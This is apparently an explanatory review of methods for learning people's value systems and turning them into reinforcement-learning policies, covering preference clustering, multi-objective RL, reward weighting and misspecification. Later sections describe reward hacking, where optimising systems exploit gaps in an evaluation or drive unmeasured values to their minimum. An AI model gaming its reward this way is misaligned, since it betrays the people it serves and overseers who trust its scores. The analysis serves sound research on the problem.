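These methods start from existing estimates of people's value systems. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* presents a method that learns the value systems from pairwise comparisons while it forms the groups. The resulting model uses one grounding for the whole society, gives each group its own set of weights, and assigns each person to one group.

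The researchers judge such a model by three measures. Coherence, as before, is the share of people's judgements about single values that the shared grounding reproduces. **Representativeness** is the share of their overall preferences that their group's value system reproduces:

$$\text{representativeness}=1-\frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j\in J}d_j$$

where $d_j$ is the share of person $j$'s choices that the group's weights get wrong. **Conciseness** measures how different the groups are. For each pair of groups, the program calculates the share of comparisons on which their weights favour different options, and conciseness is the smallest of these shares. If it is zero, two groups always want the same thing and one of them is unnecessary.

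More groups usually raise representativeness and lower conciseness. To balance the two, the researchers adapt the Dunn index, a measure from cluster analysis, and look for the highest value of

$$\frac{\text{conciseness}}{1-\text{representativeness}}$$

The program starts with random weights and a random grounding, then repeats two steps. It assigns each person to the group whose weights best reproduce their choices. Then it adjusts the weights and the grounding to fit the new groups better, while pushing the two most similar groups apart. To prioritize coherence, it raises the penalty for misjudging single values whenever coherence falls below the best level so far.

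The loop is adapted from one in MaxMin-RLHF, a method for training language models on diverse preferences. Because the loop can get stuck on a poor solution, the program keeps several candidates, sometimes changes one at random or adds or removes a group, and then continues from there.

The program learns the grounding and the weights together because a grounding can reproduce every judgement about single values and still be useless for explaining choices. In the researchers' example, the order of three options is A, C, B on one value and B, C, A on the other, and the person prefers A to B and B to C overall.

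Scores of (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (0.3, 0.3) for C fit both orders. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the totals are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which rank the options as the person does: A, then B, then C. Changing C to (0.3, 0.7) keeps both orders the same, but now no weights produce the person's ranking, because preferring A to B requires a larger weight on the first value and preferring B to C requires a larger weight on the second.

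### Three groups of Swiss train travellers

The researchers tested the method on real choices from a Swiss survey, in which 388 travellers each chose between two train routes nine times, making 3,492 choices. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and headway (the time between trains). The researchers assumed that three values guided the choices: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort.

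The model reproduced 80.7% of the choices with everyone in one group and 84.5% with three groups. The table shows the three groups, averaged over ten runs.

| Group | Travellers | Weight on time | Weight on cost | Weight on comfort | Choices reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort first | 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time first | 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost first | 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

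The paper's table gives a conciseness of 0.429 (46.1% in the text), so even the two most similar groups would disagree about more than four in ten choices.

The survey also recorded why people were travelling, but the program did not use this information. In the time-first group, 23% were on business trips, compared with 9% of all travellers. In the cost-first group, 16% were going shopping, compared with 8% overall. Members of the cost-first group also had lower incomes and were less likely to have a car available. These links make sense, and the program could not have copied them from its training data.

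The percentages are based on small numbers of people, however. They imply that 20 of the 37 business travellers were in the time-first group. Only about six of the 32 shoppers were in the cost-first group, and most of the other shoppers were in the comfort-first group.

The pattern might also reflect differences between trips more than differences between people. Someone who pays extra for a fast train to a meeting may look for the cheapest ticket for a Saturday trip, but the survey recorded only one trip purpose per person. The researchers suggest that future work separate a person's task from their values.

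### What the comfort score measures

The model achieved perfect coherence for all three values, in every run with one group or three. But the researchers generated the judgements of comfort and efficiency with rules rather than collecting them from travellers: a faster route is more time-efficient, a cheaper one is more cost-efficient, and a route with both a shorter headway and fewer changes is more comfortable. Perfect coherence therefore means that the network learned the researchers' definitions, but it isn't evidence that travellers share them. Someone who judges comfort by whether they can get a seat, for example, might not.

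The definition of comfort also left 28% of the comparisons undecided, because neither route was better on both headway and changes. The researchers left the ranking of these routes to the network. Its comfort score could use all four features of a route, including the price, so it could rank the cheaper or faster route as more "comfortable" whenever that matched what people chose.

The single-group model put 99% of the weight on comfort and practically none on time or cost. The researchers suggest that the model may have fitted its comfort score to travellers' choices in cases where comfort was undefined. If so, the score partly measures whatever travellers preferred, not just comfort. The same doubt applies to the comfort-first group, which contains two-thirds of the travellers. Researchers could check this by looking at which routes the score favours in the undefined cases, or by asking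 some travellers which route they find more comfortable.

The weights would be hard to interpret even without the gap. As with option C, the judgements don't determine the distances between scores, so the weights have no fixed scale.

Further experiments in the paper's supplement show how much accuracy the definitions cost.

| Model | Groups | Choices reproduced | Coherence (time, cost, comfort) |
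|---|---|---|---|
| One score, no values | 1 | 96.4% | about 0.5 or lower |
| Values, coherence not enforced | 1 | 89.5% | 0.64, 0.90, 0.95 |
| Values, coherence not enforced | 3 | 86.4% | 0.92, 0.79, 0.90 |
| Values, coherence enforced | 1 | 80.7% | 1, 1, 1 |
| Values, coherence enforced | 3 | 84.5% | 1, 1, 1 |
| Grounding learned first, then weights | 1 | 75.0% | 1, 1, 1 |

Going from one group to three raised accuracy by 3.8 percentage points. Relaxing the definitions raised it by 8.8 points with a single group, and dropping the values altogether raised it by 15.7. The researchers conclude that people's preferences are too complex for a weighted sum of simple values. They accept lower accuracy in exchange for a model that can explain its choices.

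The 96.4% accuracy came from a single score for everyone, which also raises the question of how much the travellers differed. Some of that accuracy may be memorisation, because the researchers measured it on the same choices they used for training. Each traveller compared different pairs of trips, so the network rarely had to reconcile two people's answers to the same question.

The groups depend on the set-up. Without enforced coherence, the program found three groups: 166 people who weighed cost and comfort about equally, 149 who put comfort first and 73 who put cost first. The time-first group, which had included the business travellers, disappeared. This version also reproduced fewer choices than the one-group version. Three groups with identical weights would have matched the one-group version, so the search for groups, or the pressure to keep them apart, must have made the fit worse.

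### How many groups to use

The researchers allowed the program up to 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9 or 12 groups, and it always used the maximum, so the number of groups was their decision. Their index was highest with two groups, but these reproduced only 81.5% of the choices, hardly more than one group did. They chose three because the improvement was easier to see. That is a reasonable judgement, but it overrides the index they were supposed to use to choose the number. The index also can't be used to test whether grouping is needed at all, because conciseness is undefined for a single group.

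In their follow-up, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues replaced the index with (1 − representativeness)/(1 + conciseness), where lower is better. Conciseness can now at most halve the result, so representativeness matters more. By this formula, three groups of Swiss travellers would score better than two unless the two groups disagreed on more than about 70% of the comparisons.

They also tested both methods on simulated people whose value systems they knew, using comparisons held out of the initial training data. There were 15 firefighters with five value systems among them, and 28 drivers with fourteen. The 2025 method reproduced 91.5% of the firefighters' preferences and 77.1% of the drivers', and tended to find too few groups. The new method, which asks further questions during training, reached 96.8% and 90.8%. It found four or five groups of firefighters, close to the actual five, but only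 four to six groups of drivers.

Using fewer groups is sometimes reasonable. If two value systems lead to the same choices, merging them does not make predictions of those choices worse, and it leaves more data for each remaining group. Extra groups can look useful when they are not, so a designer can test them on choices the program has not seen and keep adding groups as long as the predictions improve.

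If a traveller tossed a coin for each of the nine choices, a single model would match half of them on average. If the program could pick the best of three unrelated models, it would match 64% on average, even though the choices reflect no preferences.

### People who fit no group

The 2025 method assigns everyone to a group, however badly the group fits. Like coherence, representativeness is an average, so it can be 84.5% even if the model does no better than guessing for a few people. Reporting the score for each person, or at least for the worst-represented tenth, would reveal such cases. With only nine choices per traveller, though, a low individual score might be due to chance.

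The method with personal limits instead leaves such people ungrouped. At the strictest limit, it sorted the people in the energy data into one large group and several much smaller ones, and left many without a group. An ungrouped person keeps a value system that fits them perfectly, which helps if the system can treat people individually. But one person has little influence on a policy for the whole municipality.

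Some newer methods don't assign people to groups. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, describes one that fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the overall split in people's answers. If 60% of people prefer the city road, the models together should choose it 60% of the time. This preserves the disagreement without a record of who holds which view, but it provides no way to determine which model suits a particular user.

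A system with data on individual users can use a group's weights as a first estimate and adjust them as it records more of each person's choices. The first estimate would be poor for a traveller who matches none of the three Swiss groups, but these adjustments could improve it.

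## Turning value systems into behaviour

Once a planner has a group's weights, it can work out which of two finished trips the members would prefer. It also needs a policy to decide where to turn at each junction, since each turn affects which roads come next.

A system trained on one traveller's weighted rewards would have to be retrained for each new traveller and each change of mind. **Multi-objective reinforcement learning** avoids this by keeping the rewards separate. After each action, the learning program receives a list of numbers, one for each value, and the weights don't have to be set until the system is in use.

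*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) argues that a single policy is enough if designers know the right trade-off in advance and it won't change. Otherwise, the program can learn a set of policies and leave the choice until later. The paper describes an agent that watches its user's reaction after each action. If the user seems displeased, the agent apologises, revises its estimate of the user's priorities and switches to a policy that fits them better.

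### One network for all weights

Thousands of separate policies would duplicate a lot of knowledge about the same roads. Envelope Q-learning, which Runzhe Yang and colleagues introduced in 2019, instead trains one neural network that takes the current situation and the weights as inputs. For each possible action, the network estimates the agent's total future reward for each value. The program multiplies each estimate by its weight, adds the results and picks the action with the highest total.

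Suppose the car is at the junction where the city road and the highway split. The network's estimates for efficiency and sustainability are −1.8 and −2.0 for the city road, and −2.1 and −1.2 for the highway. If Ana's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the city road totals −1.84 and the highway −1.92, so the car takes the city road for her. If Ben's are 0.3 and 0.7, the city road totals −1.94 and the highway −1.47, so it takes the highway for him.

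On a longer trip, the estimates depend on the weights, because what the car collects after this junction depends on how it drives at later ones, and Ana's car will drive differently from Ben's. So the network needs the weights as an input and can't just apply them at the end.

### The Pareto front

Some policies are a bad choice for everyone, however they weigh the values. *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir, 2025) gives an example with three policies that score (5, 0), (7, 2) and (6, 3) on two values. Nobody who cares about these values should choose (5, 0), because both alternatives score higher on both values. The other two policies make up the Pareto front, and choosing between them means giving up a point on one value to gain a point on the other.

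The front shows which trade-offs are possible but not which one to make. Rodriguez-Soto and his co-authors propose using it to help a fire department write its protocols. A program would compute the policies on the front, and the department's decision-makers would pick one. The chosen policy gives each action in each situation a number from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (obligatory), so people can follow it too.

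### What weighted sums cannot select

A weighted sum cannot always reach every policy on the front. Take three policies that score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). All three are on the Pareto front, since none beats another on both values. With a weight of $w$ on the first value and $1-w$ on the second, their totals are

$$10w,\qquad 10(1-w),\qquad 4$$

At least one of the first two totals is always 5 or more, so no weights select the balanced policy. If it scored (6, 6) instead, it would win for any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6. The part of the front that weighted sums can reach has a standard name, the **convex coverage set**, which *MORAL* (2022) uses in presenting a method for learning from several experts.

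In this example, equal weights give the two extreme policies 5 points each and put the balanced one last, so equal weights need not express a wish for balance. A program that infers weights from behaviour would misread someone who always chooses (4, 4), because no weights give that policy the highest score.

How much this matters depends on whether a good average is enough. A planner that tossed a coin between the two extreme policies would average (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both values. That might suit a commuter who makes the same trip every day, but it wouldn't suit a patient who gets one treatment and wants it to do reasonably well on both values.

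### Other ways to combine values

One alternative is to set thresholds. If a policy must score at least 3 on both values, only (4, 4) qualifies. But someone has to choose the threshold, and no policy would meet a threshold of 5. A threshold also rejects a policy that narrowly misses it, however well that policy does on everything else.

A strict ranking, in which lower-ranked values only break ties, guarantees that no amount of comfort can make up for a loss of safety, but it doesn't favour balanced outcomes. In the example, it selects (10, 0) or (0, 10), depending on which value comes first.

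Non-linear rules can select the balanced policy. Vamplew and colleagues discuss two rules from work on fairness between people that can also be used to combine values. The generalised Gini function sorts the scores from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, both extreme policies get 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3, and the balanced one gets 4. The Nash social welfare function multiplies the scores and, for two scores, takes the square root. The extreme policies get 0, and the balanced one again gets 4.

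The Nash function also solves the problem of units. Recording fuel in a unit twice as large would multiply every policy's result by the same number, so the choice would stay the same. But the function only works properly if the scores are positive. The two roads have negative scores on both values. Multiplying each road's scores gives 3.6 for the city road and 2.52 for the highway, and making either road slower would increase its result.

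These non-linear rules are also harder to learn with, because a program has to apply them to the total for a whole trip. Suppose a route scores (4, 0) on its first stretch and (0, 4) on its second. The Nash function gives the whole route, which totals (4, 4), a score of 4, but it gives each stretch 0, so the stretch scores add up to 0. An ordinary learning algorithm can work step by step with a weighted sum, because weighting each step and then adding gives the same result as adding first. With a non-linear rule, the best next turn can depend on how much fuel the car has already burned, so the program has to keep track of that.

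Vamplew and colleagues think non-linear rules represent people's true preferences more accurately. They warn that most existing methods are efficient only for a small number of values. Most research covers two to four values, but a system based on Schwartz's theory would need ten.

### Learning the groups and the policies together

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use weighted sums in the algorithm from their 2026 follow-up study, SVSL-P. It learns the grounding, the groups' weights and a policy for each group at the same time. The policies come from a single network of the kind that takes weights as an input. In outline, it works like this:

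1. **Start from stored comparisons.** The program uses the earlier group-learning method on existing data until it reproduces at least 85% of people's judgements, both overall and on each value.
2. **Explore.** It picks one group's weights at random and acts on its current policy for those weights, with some random actions mixed in. It records what happens.
3. **Ask.** At regular intervals, it selects pairs of trajectories from its own recorded behaviour and shows them to a random sample of people. Each person says which is better on each value, and which they prefer overall.
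4. **Regroup.** It reassigns people to groups and adjusts the weights and the grounding, as in the earlier method. If two groups' weights differ by less than 0.05 on every value, it merges them.
5. **Update the policy.** It recalculates the rewards in its records using the new grounding and trains the network on them. Training on the records continues after every step of exploration.

The program repeats steps 2 to 5 for 200,000 steps of exploration. It asks people only about their own priorities. SVSL-P builds on PbMORL, a 2024 algorithm by Ni Mu and colleagues, but PbMORL asks for judgements under arbitrary weights. A person would have to answer as if they cared mostly about comfort and then as if they hardly cared about it.

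### Why the program asks about its own behaviour

A grounding that fits stored comparisons can still fail when a program tries to maximise it. The stored trips show what people or earlier programs did. A program searching for high scores will try actions that are not in the data, and the grounding's scores for these are guesses. If one guess is too high, the program will find that action and repeat it.

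Asking people about the program's own behaviour exposes such mistakes. If the current policy has the firefighter preparing equipment that is already prepared, the next round of questions can include that trajectory. People judge it to be bad, and its score falls.

The Firefighters results show a large gap between judging and acting. The researchers' 2025 method, which used only stored comparisons, predicted most of the simulated people's preferences correctly, but the policies they trained on its learned grounding were useless.

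They measured this with the maximum utility loss, which is the largest shortfall, across all possible sets of weights, of the best learned policy relative to the best possible one. If the policies on the true front score (7, 2) and (6, 3) on two values and a program has learned only the (6, 3) policy, the loss is 1, which occurs when all the weight is on the first value.

| World and method | Representativeness | Maximum utility loss of the groups' policies |
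|---|---|---|
| Firefighters, stored comparisons only | 0.915 | 46.65 |
| Firefighters, PbMORL | 0.922 | 1.24 |
| Firefighters, SVSL-P | 0.968 | 0.17 |
| Car, stored comparisons only | 0.771 | 18.56 |
| Car, PbMORL | 0.890 | 1.78 |
| Car, SVSL-P | 0.908 | 1.52 |

A run of Firefighters lasts at most 50 steps, and the worst score for a step is −1. An agent that loses more than 46 points must therefore have scored close to −1 on most steps, which means it spent nearly the whole run incapacitated or doing pointless things.

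In Firefighters, PbMORL predicted preferences barely better than learning from the stored comparisons did, but it produced far better policies. Accuracy on stored comparisons is therefore a poor guide to how a system will behave.

### How good the learned policies are

SVSL-P clearly did best in Firefighters. In the car world, its lead over PbMORL was small, and its loss varied between runs by about 0.64, more than twice that lead. Across every set of weights available to each method, rather than only the groups' weights, PbMORL's loss in the car world was slightly lower, at 1.10 against SVSL-P's 1.15.

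PbMORL also doesn't form groups. To compare it with SVSL-P, the researchers gave it a set of evenly spaced weights, assigned each simulated person to the best-fitting one and discarded the weights that nobody was assigned to. This typically left only two groups of firefighters.

In Firefighters, only 47.1% of SVSL-P's group policies lay exactly on the true Pareto front, compared with 40.8% for PbMORL. For each of the rest, some other policy was at least as good on both values and better on one. The shortfall was usually small, averaging 0.17 in a world where good policies earn several points per run. But some runs were much worse than others, with a standard deviation of 0.29 over ten runs with different random starting points. Representativeness varied far less, with a standard deviation of 0.01.

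Occasionally, a group's policy was slightly worse than one the network had learned for weights that no group used. In other runs, two groups with different preferences got the same policy. Distinguishing these groups helps to explain what people want but does not change the system's behaviour.

The number of questions is the main obstacle to using SVSL-P with real people. In Firefighters, 11 of the 15 simulated people judged 300 pairs of trajectories after every 500 steps. That adds up to 1.32 million judged pairs over the training run, or 88,000 per person, and each pair needs three answers. At ten seconds a pair, this would take one person about 244 hours. In the car world, the count is about 27,000 pairs per person. By the same count, PbMORL used 1.5 million judgements in Firefighters, so although Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call their feedback less intensive than PbMORL's, the saving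 is mostly that the questions are easier to answer.

These numbers also make it harder to compare SVSL-P with the 2025 method, which had only 100 comparisons from each person for each value and 100 overall. SVSL-P's advantage could come from collecting comparisons of its own behaviour or simply from having hundreds of times as much data. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the older method the same number of extra comparisons between randomly chosen trajectories.

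The simulated people also suited the method well. Each had fixed weights, and the researchers chose only weights whose best policies formed the part of the front that weighted sums can reach. Neither world included anyone like the person who wants (4, 4). The researchers suggest non-linear value systems as future work.

### Setting rewards so that the right behaviour wins

SVSL-P starts from people's weights and accepts whatever behaviour they lead to. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues instead decide which behaviour is right, then calculate weights that make it the best choice for an agent that maximises its reward. The agent can then learn with an ordinary algorithm that isn't designed to handle values.

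Five of the researchers had described the method in a workshop paper, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (2023), which is the source of the details and figures below. A value system here is a strict ranking of values. The agent's own goal, such as reaching its destination, counts as the value of achievement, and at least one other value must rank above it. The researchers call a policy ethical if it is best according to this ranking.

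Suitable weights provably always exist when the number of situations and actions is finite. In the two-road example, if sustainability ranks above efficiency, the highway is the right choice. It is 0.3 worse on efficiency and 0.8 better on sustainability than the other road. If efficiency has a weight of 1, the highway wins whenever the weight on sustainability is more than 0.3/0.8 = 0.375.

With more policies, the designer makes the same calculation for each rival and uses the largest result. If $V_1$ is a policy's total on the lower-ranked value and $V_2$ its total on the higher-ranked one, the weight on the higher-ranked value has to satisfy

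$$w_2>\max_{\rho}\frac{V_1^{\rho}-V_1^{\pi}}{V_2^{\pi}-V_2^{\rho}}$$

where $\pi$ is the ethical policy and $\rho$ stands for each policy that does worse on the higher-ranked value. In a finite problem, this maximum is a finite number, so a large enough weight exists. For three or more values, the proof combines the lower-ranked ones into a single reward and repeats the argument.

But the weight can become very large. If the highway saved only 0.01 units of fuel, the weight on sustainability would have to be more than 30. Under a strict ranking, the smallest saving justifies any delay, and few drivers think that way. The method suits values that people want to put first, such as not running anyone over.

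To find the weights, the researchers' algorithm takes three steps. It computes all the policies that are best for some set of positive weights, then sorts them by the ranking and takes the top one, $\pi^*$. Finally, it solves a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem:

$$\min_{w}\; w\cdot V^{\pi^*}\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot V^{\pi^*}\ge w\cdot V^{\pi}+\epsilon\ \text{ for every other policy }\pi,\quad w_i>0,\quad w_{\text{achievement}}=1$$

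The constraint makes the ethical policy beat every other policy by at least a small margin $\epsilon$. The algorithm minimises the ethical policy's total reward because the researchers assume that rewards cost the designer something.

They tried it on the car world that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues later used. A car drives on a grid with two pedestrians, who choose at random where to cross. At each step it can move up, left or right by up to two cells. It gets 14 points for achievement when it arrives and loses 1 point at each step before that. It loses 10 points on safety for hitting a pedestrian and 10 on comfort for driving over a bumpy area.

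With safety ranked first, then comfort, then achievement, the algorithm found 14 candidate policies. The ethical one scores 6 on achievement and 0 on both comfort and safety, so the car arrives without hitting anyone or crossing a bump. A car rewarded only for arriving scores 10 on achievement, −20 on comfort and −7.5 on safety. The algorithm weighted achievement at 1, comfort at 0.75 and safety at 0.55, and a car trained on the reward combined with these weights learned the ethical policy.

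The lowest-ranked value gets the largest of these weights and the highest-ranked value the smallest, almost the reverse of what one might expect. The weights work on this map because the car can avoid pedestrians with only a short delay. On a map where avoiding a pedestrian meant waiting six extra steps, the car would lose 6 points by waiting and only 5.5 by hitting the pedestrian, so hitting the pedestrian would give the higher reward. The designer would have to run the algorithm again for the new map.

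In this example, a larger safety weight would have given more protection without reducing the ethical car's reward. The car never incurs a safety penalty, so its total reward is 6 whatever the safety weight. There is therefore no reason for the linear program to return a weight of 0.55 rather than 100.

The guarantee therefore applies only to the world the designer has modelled. To compute the candidate policies, the algorithm needs an accurate description of how that world responds to each action, and the car must detect its own position and those of the pedestrians. The reward for each value must also measure what people mean by it. Even then, the proof covers only what the best policy is, so an agent that stops learning too early can still end up with a worse one.

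Computing the candidate policies is also slow when there are many values. The researchers measured this in an artificial grid world with one dimension per value. With seven cells along each dimension, the whole algorithm took about 6 seconds for four values, 49 seconds for five, 12 minutes for six and nearly five hours for seven. With more than seven values, almost every grid they tried took over ten hours.

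Changing the ranking afterwards takes only a fraction of a second, because the program can reuse the candidate policies and repeat just the last two steps. For larger worlds, some of the same researchers are looking for approximations. In *Safety embedding*, a report on work in progress, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) use deep learning for the case with only two objectives, a task and safety, where safety always takes priority.

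## How errors in the specification reach behaviour

**Misspecification** is a mismatch between the values, meanings, weights or assumptions in a system and those of the people it serves. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cite the risk of misspecification as a reason to learn values from people instead of writing them by hand. Learning avoids some mistakes, but it relies on an assumption about how people's choices reflect their values, and that assumption can also be wrong.

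An error in the specification does no harm until it changes what the system does. The highway is Ben's best route whenever his weight on efficiency is below about 0.73, so a planner that estimates the weight at 0.6 when it is really 0.3 still chooses the highway. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines reward misspecification as the training reward's failure to rank outputs as the developers' true objective would.

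### Which part is wrong

| Wrong part | Example |
|---|---|
| List of values | The planner has no label for child safety, so it sends drivers past a school to save a minute. |
| Grounding | It measures safety by the speed limit, so an icy lane scores as well as a dry one. |
| Weights | It gives fuel 15% of the weight for a driver who cares only about time and comfort. |
| Combining rule | It adds up the scores of treatments for a patient who wants a tolerable result on every value, and picks an extreme one. |
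| Link between choices and values | It concludes that Ben values speed because he took the city road, when he didn't know that the highway had reopened. |

Some earlier problems fit more than one row. Recording fuel in a different unit reversed a traveller's choice because the weights no longer matched the grounding. The comfort score in the Swiss train model may reflect whatever travellers preferred, which would make both the grounding and the weights misleading.

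An error in one part can also cause an error in another. If the planner has no label for scenery and Ana keeps driving along the coast, the program can only account for those trips using the values it does have. It may infer that she doesn't mind wasting time.

A small grounding error can do a lot of damage if it rewards a means as though it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for a small model world. The agent receives a large reward *M* for reaching the goal, but then spends a very long time in an ordinary state that gives no reward. If the designer also gives *M*/20 for each step in a useful intermediate state, the agent gets more reward on average by staying there forever. Similarly, a hospital system that got a little credit for each test, as well as credit for a cure, might never stop testing.

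### An omission in numbers

Suppose a system divides twelve units of effort among three values. The true benefit is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so each extra unit spent on a value helps less than the one before. The best split is 4, 4, 4, which gives a benefit of 2 + 2 + 2 = 6.

If the designers leave out the third value, the system counts only the first two square roots and chooses 6, 6, 0. Its own score rises from 4 to 4.90, while the true benefit falls from 6 to 4.90.

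The harm is harder to notice if the system starts from a poor split:

| Split | System's own score | True benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 10 | 2.00 | 5.16 |
| 2, 2, 8 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

Both columns rise over the first three rows, so a check of the system's early work would show that higher scores went with better results. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes the same pattern in language models. Early in training, a high reward goes with genuine quality, but this stops being true once the model produces outputs unlike those the reward was built on.

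A system that is only partly driven by its score loses less. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, use a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 for how far an agent follows its evaluation rather than the true objective. If $w_i$ is a value's true weight and $r_i$ its weight in the evaluation, the agent behaves as if the weight were

$$\tilde w_i=\begin{cases}\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluation measures value } i\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

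In the example, all the true weights are 1. With $\lambda=0.5$, the third value gets half the weight of the others. The split is then 5.33, 5.33 and 1.33, and the true benefit is 5.77. With $\lambda=0.9$, the true benefit falls to 5.13.

Wang and Huang prove that some loss is unavoidable whenever an evaluation leaves out part of what matters and resources are limited. They call reward hacking, the exploitation of gaps in an evaluation, "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". But their theorem doesn't show that the loss is large, and at $\lambda=0.5$ it is less than 4%.

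They also argue that the problem gets worse as agents gain tools, because designers have to check how the tools work in combination. If every pair interacts, ten tools give 55 things to check and a hundred give 5,050. Unless evaluation budgets grow as fast, the share of these that gets checked tends towards zero. That share counts every interaction equally, though, and most pairs may hardly matter.

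### When the loss has no limit

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when an omission from a system's objective can do unlimited damage. In its model, the world has $L$ attributes that people care about. People's utility $U(s)$ increases with every attribute, but a constraint $C(s)\le 0$ limits how high they can all be at once. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The system maximises a score that depends on fewer than $L$ of the attributes.

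Their first theorem is that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its score is at its minimum. Otherwise the system could raise its score by reducing an omitted attribute further and using the freed resources to increase an attribute that the score includes. This is why the third value gets 0 in the split 6, 6, 0.

The second theorem gives the conditions for arbitrarily large loss. For any level of utility, the states that are both possible and at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. The minimum value of an omitted attribute must also be low enough. Under these conditions, optimizing any fixed, incomplete score eventually drives utility below any given level.

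The twelve-unit example doesn't meet the second condition, because giving a value no units reduces the total benefit by at most what that value contributed. Suppose instead that the benefit is the sum of the natural logarithms of the three amounts, as it might be if people needed all three things to live. The split 4, 4, 4 then gives 4.16. Leaving 0.01 units for the third value and dividing the rest equally between the other two gives −1.02. Leaving 0.0001 units gives −5.63, and the benefit keeps falling without limit as the third amount approaches zero.

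The theorem assumes that all the attributes compete for the same resources. If saving fuel also makes streets quieter, a planner whose score leaves out noise may still reduce it. The theorem also assumes that the system keeps optimising the same score indefinitely, which the paper's remedies aim to prevent.

One remedy is to keep the omitted attributes at their present level. Starting from 1, 3, 8, the system could then move only to 2, 2, 8, which raises the true benefit from 5.56 to 5.66. Any rise in the score is now a real gain, but the true benefit never reaches 6. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that it is hard to make a system protect a large and unknown set of things.

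The other remedy is to let a person revise the score at regular intervals. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the system could ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the next check, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. The researchers therefore assume that the system doesn't waste what it takes. The person should then put into the score the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, the utility gained per unit of resource:

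$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

In the square-root example, the sensitivity of a value with $x$ units is $1/(2\sqrt{x})$. When the three values have 1, 1 and 10 units, the first two have a sensitivity of 0.5 and the third 0.16, so the person scores the first two. The system shifts effort to them until each value has 4 units and a sensitivity of 0.25, and then the person has to stop it. If the checks are too far apart, the system overshoots.

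Combining the two remedies works best in theory. The person scores only the most and least sensitive attributes and freezes the rest, then repeats this with a new choice of attributes. From 1, 1, 10, the system might move to 5.5, 1, 5.5, then to 3.25, 3.25, 5.5, and continue towards 4, 4, 4. The researchers prove that this process reaches the best possible state, but only under the difficult assumptions of both remedies.

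Choosing attributes by sensitivity also requires the person to know how much the omitted attributes currently matter. This is realistic for a value that people can recognise but can't put into a formula, but not for one that nobody notices until it is gone.

### Values or irrationality

A program that learns weights from choices needs a model of how people choose. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) separates a person into a reward function, which describes what they want, and a "planner", which contains all their biases and mistakes and turns wants into actions, which are all that an observer sees.

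Suppose Ana takes the city road every day. She may want speed and plan well, she may want to be slow and plan so badly that she always does the opposite of what she wants, or she may have no preference and take the road out of habit. All three explanations fit every trip she makes. When the weights of two values can't be identified because the values are correlated, trips on a different map can help. But they can't help distinguish these three explanations, because each can be extended to cover the new trips.

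Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well, taking the simplest, also fails. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function. Together, these must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. The habit explanation is hardly longer than that description. The reversed explanation, in which Ana wants to be slow, is about as long as the sensible one, because adding two minus signs to the sensible one's program produces it.

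The sensible explanation is probably longer than the habit one because it has to record how strongly each bias affects a person. For example, it has to explain why an irrelevant number seems to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This last step of the argument is informal, as the researchers acknowledge. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

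Their own reply is that people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree in these judgments. People must therefore share some "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation alone, and designers could build these into a program.

Value-aware systems already contain such assumptions. They don't allow negative weights, which rules out the possibility that Ana wants to be slow. Their method for inferring weights also treats better actions as more likely, which rules out a planner that always picks the worst action. Asking Ana why she takes the city road adds evidence only if the program assumes that her answers usually reflect her values. Since some assumption is necessary, it matters how much harm a slightly wrong one does.

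### Which wrong assumptions are safe

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) studies the three usual models of how people choose. The first assumes that people always take the best action. The second, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that the probability of an action grows exponentially with the reward it can lead to. The third, maximum causal entropy, assumes that people trade reward against randomness in their behaviour. The method that inferred Ana's weights belongs to this third family.

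The table shows which errors in each model still let a program learn a reward function that is correct by each column's definition.

| Assumed model | Same best policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Always the best action | none | not possible even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann rationality | any pattern of mistakes, if the best action is the likeliest and no action has zero probability | only a wrong guess about how random people are |
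| Maximum causal entropy | some, with no simple description | only a wrong guess about how random people are |

A program that only has to find the best route can therefore assume Boltzmann rationality even if the assumption is somewhat inaccurate. If Ana takes her best road most often, the program will identify it however she distributes her mistakes among the others. If she usually takes a worse road out of habit, the program will wrongly infer that she prefers it. But a value-aware system also needs her ranking of the other roads in case her first choice closes, and that requires a much more accurate model of her mistakes.

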